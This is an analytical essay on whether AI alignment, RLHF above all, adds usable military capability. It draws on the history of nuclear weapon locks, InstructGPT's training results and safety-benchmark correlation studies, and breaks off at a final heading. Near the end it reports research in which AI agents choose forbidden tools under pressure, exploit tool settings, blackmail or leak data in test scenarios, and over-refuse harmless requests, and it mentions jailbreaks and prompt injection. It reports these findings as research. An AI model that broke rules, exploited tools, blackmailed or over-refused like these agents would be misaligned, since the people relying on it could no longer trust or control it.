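A dispersed force survives an attack much better than a concentrated one. Suppose an army keeps 100 bombs in two depots because it does not trust anyone else to hold them. An enemy that can destroy five sites in a surprise attack would destroy all 100. If locks make the army willing to spread the bombs evenly over 20 sites, the same attack leaves 75. The bombs are no more powerful than before, but the army can count on being able to use far more of them.

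Kennedy's halt to dispersal gives this reasoning some historical support, since doubts about control were limiting what the United States did with its weapons. But the locks were not the only thing that mattered. Installation was slow, and Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, so the United States was evidently willing to leave weapons abroad without them. The locks made stationing weapons abroad easier to justify, but it is hard to say how many weapons would have stayed in the United States without them.

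Locks came later for missiles based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report. But there was a danger of unauthorised use in American forces as well as allied ones. Bellovin quotes a senior officer in the American bomber and missile force who used to worry that his commander, General Power, was unstable and could launch the force himself.

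The Soviet Union had reasons both to welcome the locks and to fear them. It was deeply afraid of West Germany, and a lock that kept German crews from firing American weapons on their own removed one of its worst dangers. A dispersed force was also harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so Washington had less reason to fire early for fear of losing it. But Moscow also faced usable nuclear weapons closer to its own troops. Whether the benefits to Moscow outweighed this threat would have depended on how likely Soviet leaders thought an American president was to order the weapons' use, as in the calculation with *a*, *u* and *r*.

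### What Washington told Moscow

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States' decisions to share this technology with some countries and withhold it from others depended on how hard it was to hand over. An official can describe a simple safeguard in a speech, but helping another country with a complex one requires specialists from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of their knowledge comes from practice. Their conversations may extend to the design of the weapons themselves.

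In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American officials wanted Moscow to hear about the locks and consider similar ones. The idea was easy to share because one of the devices in Wiesner's plan was little more than a combination lock over a socket. McNaughton could explain what the locks did without telling Soviet engineers anything useful about building a bomb.

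Fear of a more usable Soviet arsenal evidently did not stop him, and the declassified text of Kennedy's order and Wiesner's memo does not discuss that danger. Both documents concern American weapons, so they cannot settle what officials thought about Soviet ones. But if the government had given the danger much weight, it would hardly have publicized the idea six months after adopting it.

Ding's explanation fits a later episode less well. Bellovin says that the United States offered the technology itself to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined because they preferred to have "people watching people who watched still other people", with the army, the KGB and a political officer sharing control of the weapons. That year the two governments signed an agreement that each would maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, as it saw fit.

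The Soviet Union later built elaborate technical controls. Its leaders had to approve a launch in several steps, each with a time limit, and if time ran out, the devices that blocked a launch switched back on. Although this looks to an outsider like a way to prevent war by delay, the American analyst Bruce Blair pointed out that the designers also meant it to speed up command, so that leaders could release their weapons before incoming missiles arrived. Like the American locks, the Soviet controls helped ensure that weapons would always fire when ordered, as well as never fire without orders.

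### China and Pakistan

China asked for the technology in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration declined. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that American officials feared the Chinese would learn too much about American weapons. That worry about secrecy differs from a worry that China would use a locked arsenal more boldly, although a government could easily have both.

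Changes in the locks partly explain the difference between 1962 and the 1990s. Early locks were add-ons, though Wiesner had already urged that future weapons have electronic locks built into their circuits. Because a built-in lock is part of the weapon, it is harder to bypass but also harder to explain without explaining the weapon. Ding's account fits the Chinese case here, and it also helps explain why Washington assisted Russia with nuclear security in the same decade, when American and Russian weapons scientists had much closer working contact.

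Such contact can end. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, says that strategic competition has ended official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security. The two countries had opened a joint training centre outside Beijing only ten years earlier. Experts still met there in July 2026, but they had no authority to share government secrets.

Pakistan was a harder case because its arsenal looked more vulnerable to theft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to offer it permissive action links. Sanger and Broad reported that many government nuclear experts favoured the idea, while others feared giving away American secrets. They also reported that the administration finally decided the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch that would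 let Washington turn off their weapons.

The legal obstacle was more serious for Pakistan than for China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons or acquire control over them. China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested a bomb before 1967. Pakistan has the bomb but doesn't qualify, so giving it even a device meant to prevent unauthorised use might count as forbidden help. American law also restricts sharing information about weapon design with any foreign country.

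In Pakistan's case, at least, some American arms-control specialists did warn that locks could make an arsenal more usable. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a quick or unauthorised launch difficult. The specialists feared that locks might make its generals comfortable keeping complete weapons in the field. The same effect had persuaded American generals to accept locks on their own weapons. But the specialists did not make the decision, and officials told reporters that the reasons for not sharing the locks were law and secrecy.

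Officials may not have given reporters all their reasons, and a legal objection is easier to admit than distrust of an ally. Still, the known record contains little evidence that Washington withheld locks mainly because it feared what Pakistan could do with a better-controlled arsenal. Pakistani officials later said they had developed their own code locks, so the refusal did not keep the country's weapons unlocked for good.

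### How far the comparison with AI goes

A lock restrains the people around a weapon, whereas alignment changes what the weapon tries to do. A bomb has no aims, so it will never look for a way around its lock. The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link is therefore a control on who may give the system instructions, such as a code that an officer must enter before a drone swarm accepts a target. Entering the code would not make a disobedient swarm obey.

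A lock makes an unordered attack less likely and leaves the weapon's performance about the same. In the earlier example, alignment made unordered attacks rarer and ordered ones more reliable. A lock that only made unordered attacks rarer would make the rival safer, however hostile it believed the other government to be. The rival would be worse off only if the owner responded by deploying more weapons, placing them closer to the rival or becoming readier to use them. Alignment can lead to the same responses, and it also directly improves the system's performance. Moscow's apparent lack of alarm about American locks is therefore weak evidence that a rival would be calm about American progress in alignment.

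Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a control is in use. Blair claimed that the launch code for American missiles was eight zeros for years, which would have made it useless as a secret. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, cautioned that Blair had confused permissive action links with other systems that control use. Whichever system Blair was describing, a foreign government could have learned from a speech that the United States had locks and still not known who held the codes.

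The comparison between locks and alignment training is weakest when it comes to sharing them. An engineer can take apart a good lock without learning its code, and explaining how the lock works doesn't help anyone build a bigger bomb. But locks became harder to share as engineers built them deeper into the weapon. Alignment training resembles those later locks because it changes the same numbers in the model that produce all its other abilities. A developer could describe a separate filter that blocks certain commands much as McNaughton described a lock, but explaining how to train a model to follow instructions may also explain how to build a better model. That would make sharing alignment research riskier than sharing locks.

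## How RLHF made InstructGPT more capable

InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2022, is a well-documented case of alignment training also making a system more useful. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train its existing model, GPT-3, to do what users asked. People who compared the two strongly preferred InstructGPT, although the extra training took less than a fiftieth of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. This is some of the best evidence that alignment raises usable capability, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was new ability and how much was ability GPT-3 already had.

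### A safety method with a second purpose

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to earn more of it. This works well for video games, which keep score. But it is hard to write a formula that scores a robot on scrambling an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula may learn to get a high score without scrambling the egg.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to the fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers do not share. They thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing that fear. They also wrote that overcoming the difficulty would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning, so the method had both a safety purpose and a commercial one from the start.

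In their experiments, a person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the first program learned to behave in ways that got high predicted rewards. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify with a formula. The same training gave the robot a new skill and made its behaviour fit people's wishes more closely. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the task's true reward, perhaps because it gave the program more guidance along the way.

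### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to follow instructions. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with a list of other story ideas. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

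The contractors began by writing good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

OpenAI then built a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The reward model learned to give each answer a score, so that the answer the contractor preferred would score higher than the other one in the pair. For a single pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

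loss = −log σ(*r*ʷ − *r*ˡ),

where *r*ʷ is the score of the preferred answer, *r*ˡ is the score of the other, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

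In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then made high-scoring answers more likely. This saved money because no contractor had to read the answers. But a reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, so a language model trained heavily to raise its scores may learn to produce bad answers that score well.

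OpenAI limited this risk with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's default for β was 0.02. Suppose that an answer has 100 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model handles, and that training has made each of them twice as likely. The penalty is then 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points of reward, so a change that large has to earn a good deal more reward to be worthwhile.

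Neither formula contains a term for safety. The reward model learns whatever the contractors prefer, and during training OpenAI instructed them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with a particular group of contractors, researchers and customers, and don't claim to have aligned it with human values in general. An army could use the same formulas and have its own officers rank the answers.

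### What InstructGPT gained

The largest versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT each have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Contractors comparing these two models preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

OpenAI measured the computing used for training in petaflop/s-days, the work a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. GPT-3 took 3,640. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point better value than training larger models.

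InstructGPT also improved on measures other than contractors' preferences, which may reflect a liking for a polite tone rather than capability. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also kept to explicit limits more often, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. OpenAI's researchers took such results to mean that the models were "more reliable and easier to control".

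The security argument depends on whether a model that follows good instructions better will also follow bad ones better. OpenAI tested this directly by having the models continue pieces of text under three kinds of instruction and scoring the toxicity of the results with an automatic tool. These are the scores of the largest models, and higher scores mean more toxic text.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
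|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. But the toxicity gap between the respectful and biased settings was 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT, so the user's instruction had about four times as much effect on InstructGPT. This is only one automatic measure of one kind of harm, and the prompts asked for nothing worse than offensive text. Still, the result matches what premise 1 of the security argument predicts, because the training increased the user's control in both directions. Ouyang and colleagues warned that models that follow intentions better are also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation.

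### What it lost, and how OpenAI repaired it

OpenAI found that RLHF also made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests of language ability. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on its old task while it learned the new one. The table shows scores for the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

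| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without the old text | RLHF with the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading that needs counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

A stronger drift penalty did not work as well. In trials on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the lost scores. The old text did not reverse every loss either. Without worked examples in the prompt, the final InstructGPT model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

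OpenAI wanted a low alignment tax, meaning little performance lost to alignment, for safety reasons. A large loss would tempt developers to use models that are more capable but less aligned. A rival government may see a low tax differently, because a method whose benefits make up for any lost performance gives its opponent a reason to adopt obedient systems quickly, when a high tax would have been a reason to delay.

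### A tax on small models and a bonus for large ones

The AI company Anthropic found that the alignment tax depends on the size of the model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be helpful and avoid harm, then gave the models standard tests of knowledge, language and common sense. The small models did worse after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better when the prompt had no worked examples and about the same when it had some. Bai and colleagues call such gains alignment bonuses, and their answer to whether alignment training compromises capability is "an almost-categorical no".

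They point out that nearly all the human feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better than small ones, which could bias the comparison.

The bonus extended to coding, even though the feedback contained almost no code. Anthropic gave models it had trained on computer code the same RLHF as its chat models, and the largest one became better at writing short programs. But the improvement was modest, and putting a couple of examples of good code in the prompt of the model from before RLHF worked slightly better. When the prompt contained faulty code, RLHF did not help.

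Later work shows that reinforcement learning does not always make a language model more capable. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that a model trained with PPO did much worse on general language tasks than the supervised model it started from. The drop was smaller when the reward treated different kinds of question differently, so reward design matters as well as model size.

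Anthropic's work also separates helpfulness from harmlessness, which "alignment" often covers together. Its contractors judged the two in separate conversations, and a reward model trained on only one did worse than chance at predicting judgements about the other. Early in the project, the models learned too much harmlessness and too little helpfulness, and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Anthropic partly solved this by training on more helpfulness prompts. But it was far easier to get harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful.

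Harmlessness would reassure a rival state, but it can make a model less useful to its owner. A government that builds its own system can train it for helpfulness alone, and Anthropic's results suggest that the system would lose little usefulness.

### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant are now old systems. By 2025, RLHF was one of several kinds of training that developers used after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Another kind replaces part of the human feedback with written principles that the model applies to its own answers. In a third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues,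 2025) describes this last method as the main force behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1.

Developers use verifiable rewards to make models more capable, and few would call that alignment, so the share of a new model's ability that comes from alignment methods has probably fallen since 2022. But training with verifiable rewards uses the same basic step as RLHF. The model produces several answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Research on verifiable rewards can therefore help show what RLHF did to GPT-3.

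Bai and colleagues asked in 2022 whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on some of what it could already do. They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. One clue was that, during most of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the model's drift from its starting point. A simple mathematical argument predicts this relation when training makes only small adjustments to a model's behaviour. Drawing many answers from the original model and keeping the best ones gives a similar curve.

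Yue and colleagues tested the question by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With one attempt, it measures how reliable a model is, which is roughly its usable capability, while with hundreds it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all, or its latent capability.

Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their original versions when each had one attempt at a problem. When the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On one set of science and maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the working for 25 hard problems that an original model had occasionally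 answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Anthropic's coding test had come out differently. Its RLHF model stayed ahead of the original even with 100 attempts. But a better prompt raised the original model's score slightly more than RLHF had, so the original model evidently had the skill already.

The way verifiable rewards work helps to explain why they seldom add ability. In a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then uses each attempt's advantage, which is

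(reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns to do more of what worked. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model would need to learn from exactly these problems to go beyond its existing ability.

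They got round this by giving the model, before each round of training, a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts. After three rounds, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the original models did. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered that figure by 0.5 points. The new ability seems to have come largely from the teacher's solutions, which fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

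Whether reinforcement learning can give models new abilities is still an open question. Cai and colleagues cite other studies in which longer and more careful training extended what models could do. Both groups also worked with open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on maths, so their results may not apply to the leading systems of 2026. But for InstructGPT, the evidence suggests that RLHF mainly drew out abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI's researchers noted that GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks if a user worded the prompt carefully. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but only 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-designed prompt with examples.

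### Why drawing it out is enough for the security argument

A rival state has to worry about what a government's AI can do when the government gives it an order, whether the ability is new or was in the model all along.

Suppose a model can break into a certain military network in 5% of its attempts. It would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994), so it has the ability by the measure that Yue and colleagues use. But the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who would then fix the vulnerability. A commander who gets only one attempt has a 5% chance of success. If training raises the model's success rate to 80%, that chance becomes 16 times larger, although the score for 100 attempts hardly changes.

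The gain is smaller when failure has few consequences. If the attackers have an exact copy of the target network, they can let the untrained model try 100 times on the copy, then use the method that works once on the real network. Drawing out a model's ability therefore adds the most usable force to operations that nobody can rehearse or repeat, which probably include a surprise attack on an alert enemy.

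Drawing out a model's abilities also has a limit. If a model has no chance of succeeding at a task, no amount of ordinary reinforcement learning will change that. RLHF alone could not turn GPT-3 into a weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence. The limit on what a model can do is set mostly by pre-training, which needs far more computing than RLHF and is harder to hide.

A government with a powerful but unreliable model might make it usable with a few per cent of the computing used to train it, as OpenAI did, by drawing out abilities the model already had. It would not need to build a new data centre that satellites could see. A rival's intelligence service that watched the model fail could therefore not safely conclude that it would still fail six months later.

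### The dispute over dual use

Researchers disagree about what it means that one method can serve both safety and capability. AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity no matter who applies it. His argument fits RLHF well, because the same training that made InstructGPT more truthful also made it produce more toxic text when asked to.

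Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in the same year that it is hard to separate alignment research from capabilities research by their effects, because a single advance often contributes to both. He suggested defining alignment research by its subject instead, emphasising the worst things a system might do and the thinking that produces its behaviour. Much of RLHF would then be some way from the centre of the field, because it mainly improves ordinary answers.

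Ngo's definition may help a funder decide which research to support, but it would do little to reassure a rival state. Commanders planning a limited attack also care about the worst things their weapons might do. Research on rare failures could add more usable force than RLHF did, even if it never raised scores on ordinary tests.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post by members of the company AE Studio, is more optimistic. It argues that researchers had long expected safety to reduce AI's performance, but that this now looks less likely. If alignment makes systems better, companies will want it for commercial reasons, so safety will not depend on their goodwill.

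One weakness of this view is that companies would adopt a profitable technique whether or not anyone called it safety research. Researchers who worry about catastrophe would still have to develop and pay for the techniques that bring no profit. Refusal training might be one of these, since it was what made the model less useful in Anthropic's results. The problem is worse between states, because if obedience makes AI more profitable and refusal makes it less profitable, competition will spread obedience, the part of alignment that rivals have most reason to fear.

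None of this shows that researchers should have kept RLHF to themselves. GPT-3 would still have had its latent capability, and better prompts had already drawn out part of it. Without RLHF, users would also have had a model that made things up about twice as often.

### From alignment technique to censor's tool

In *Position*, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make the most detailed case that alignment methods already serve bad principals. They describe how a censor could use each of the three stages at which developers control a language model.

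| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship or manipulation | Difficulty and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before pre-training | Removing personal details, adult material and poor-quality text | Removing historical events or whole points of view | Very expensive, but shapes what the model knows |
| Training after pre-training, including RLHF | Making the model helpful and harmless | Choosing loyal contractors or guidelines that favour one ideology | Moderate to high cost; lasting, but others can train it away or get round it |
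| Controls while the model is in use | Hidden instructions and filters that block dangerous answers | Hidden instructions and filters that block political answers | Cheap and quick, but superficial |

Most of the evidence cited for state censorship comes from China, whose rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies screen training data for forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has helped build a collection of approved texts. After pre-training, companies reportedly have to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. *Financial Times* reporters saw a model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it, probably because a filter had caught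 the answer.

A company's owner can do the same without a government. Elon Musk said he would fix answers he disliked from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, and changes to its hidden instructions apparently moved it towards his political views. But some of the changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler. A more precise alignment method would have spared Musk this embarrassment and made the manipulation harder to notice, which is a small-scale example of the bad principal problem.

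These cases do not show that alignment methods add much military force. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can also censor AI without such methods, by banning foreign models. And refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is far simpler than carrying out a military plan in which many things must go right.

Western models give more censored answers in simplified Chinese than in other languages, apparently because so much of the Chinese text available for training has passed through state censorship. Their developers did not intend this. A state can therefore influence a rival's models to some extent, without access to them, by controlling the text they learn from.

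Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because unaligned models also do harm and the danger grows as systems act with less supervision. They favor competition among many models, better public education and independent audits of how developers align their systems. Audits depend on a government willing to enforce them, so they fail when the government is itself the censor. For that case, they propose standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Such tests work on a public chatbot, which anyone can ask about Tiananmen Square to see whether it refuses, but a foreign government cannot run them on a model that its rival's army keeps on its own computers.

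## What a rival can learn from safety benchmark scores

AI developers usually support a claim that a new model is safer by citing its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Foreign governments can read those scores too. But a better score may come from a more careful developer, a stronger model or a system that is nearly ready for military use, and a rival would want to react differently to each.

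Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* how often a better safety score simply reflects a stronger model. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

### One capability score per model

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models that anyone can download and collected their results on 12 capability tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical exam questions. They combined the 12 results into one number for each model:

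capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

Here *z*₁ is how far the model scored above or below the average on the first test, in standard deviations, and *w*₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, picks the weights that spread the models' combined scores out most. The strongest model, Mixtral 8x22B, got 4.85, and the weakest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, got −7.56. This combined score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

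The researchers then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, having turned every benchmark round so that a higher score meant a safer model. To compare two rankings of *n* models, they used the Spearman correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

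Capability tests correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.4 as low. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

### Which scores follow capability

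| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives more helpful answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups more equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
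| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Is less inclined to repeat the user's own opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

QuALITY counts as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in work on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. MT-Bench is a common measure of alignment with human preferences. A developer could raise its scores on both by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting its score on one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety result, even though scores on that part correlate with capability at 0.77.

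The way a benchmark keeps score can matter as much as its subject. Calibration, for example, is a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. For answers that a model gives with confidence *c* and gets right a fraction *p* of the time, the score is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and lower is better. A model that claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. A model that claims 85% and is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, but it scores about 0.06. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores on a general knowledge test. With a measure that leaves out the second term, the correlation was 0.20.

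These correlations do not show what causes what. A stronger model may follow instructions better because it understands them better, but the training of InstructGPT showed that alignment work can also make a given model more useful. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research, but their data cannot establish that. A benchmark's scores may correlate with capability across 26 models and still record a real safety improvement when a developer changes the training of one of them. An outsider who sees only the published score cannot tell whether it reflects greater capability or better safety training.

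### What later studies found

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and broadly supports the finding. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with scores on capability tests than with scores on other tests of the same property. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

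Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models differently. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A foreign analyst who reads that a model is "safer" therefore needs to know which test the developer used.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, capability is a much poorer guide to safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored about 20 models on general knowledge and science. Models with higher scores were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the group to 40 models, and both estimates are uncertain. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores also differed in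 safety, so developers' choices probably matter.

Wang and colleagues found that a weak model can look safe because it fails at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out such tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored best of the 18 models tested, though it was one of the weakest at science questions. On another benchmark, where models judge records of agents' behaviour, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

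A stronger model is also not reliably safer than a weaker one from the same family. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores the physical and social harm in models' answers, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the safety score by 0.09. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared large and small models under pressure to meet a performance target. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one was safe, often because it looked deeper into its tools and found settings to exploit. In the Qwen family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one was not.

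A good score may also depend on easy conditions. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool that kept failing and a forbidden one that would finish the job, then added pressure, such as a deadline or the chance to gain more autonomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the forbidden tool 79% of the time under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one, although the warnings about its effects were the same. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability had little to do with these choices.

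Ren and colleagues' result therefore holds best for tests of knowledge and helpfulness, and least well for tests of how an agent acts when it has a reason to misbehave.

### What each safety property does for its owner

A rival state cares less about whether a safety benchmark score correlates with capability than about how the measured property would help the government that owns the system.

| Safety property | Effect on the owner | What a rival could infer from an improvement |
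|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Raises usable capability | Orders are more likely to succeed |
| Truthfulness and calibration | Raise usable capability, because commanders can rely on the system's reports | Plans built on the system's advice are more likely to work |
| Refusing misuse by outsiders | Barely affects the owner | The developer takes misuse seriously |
| Aversion to seeking power | Might limit the owner | The system may be harder to use for conquest, if the army's version has the same aversion |

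Refusals barely affect the owner because the owner can remove them. British and American government institutes tested leading American models with the outer safeguards switched off to measure how well the models could attack computer networks. A defence ministry could ask for the same arrangement. But resistance to trickery has a military use, because an agent that ignores a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is harder for an enemy to hijack. That kind of robustness therefore belongs in the same category as following instructions.

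The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests aversion to power by measuring how much power an AI player gathers in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did somewhat worse on it (a correlation of −0.46). A model that won't take power for itself is easier for its owner to control. A rival might be reassured if the model also refused to help its owner dominate other people, because that would limit the owner. A score from a game cannot show whether a model has only the first aversion or both.

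Ren and colleagues recommend safety benchmarks whose scores do not closely track general capability, since progress on them is more likely to be real progress on safety. Such progress could still threaten a foreign government. On RuLES, which tests whether a model keeps to simple rules, the correlation with capability was 0.42 for easy cases but only 0.16 when a user tried to trick the model into breaking them. A commander would want a drone swarm to keep following orders in the same way while an enemy interferes. Reducing sycophancy, which was worse in stronger models, would also help an intelligence service a great deal, because the model would not just repeat the service chief's opinions.

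### One announcement, two inferences

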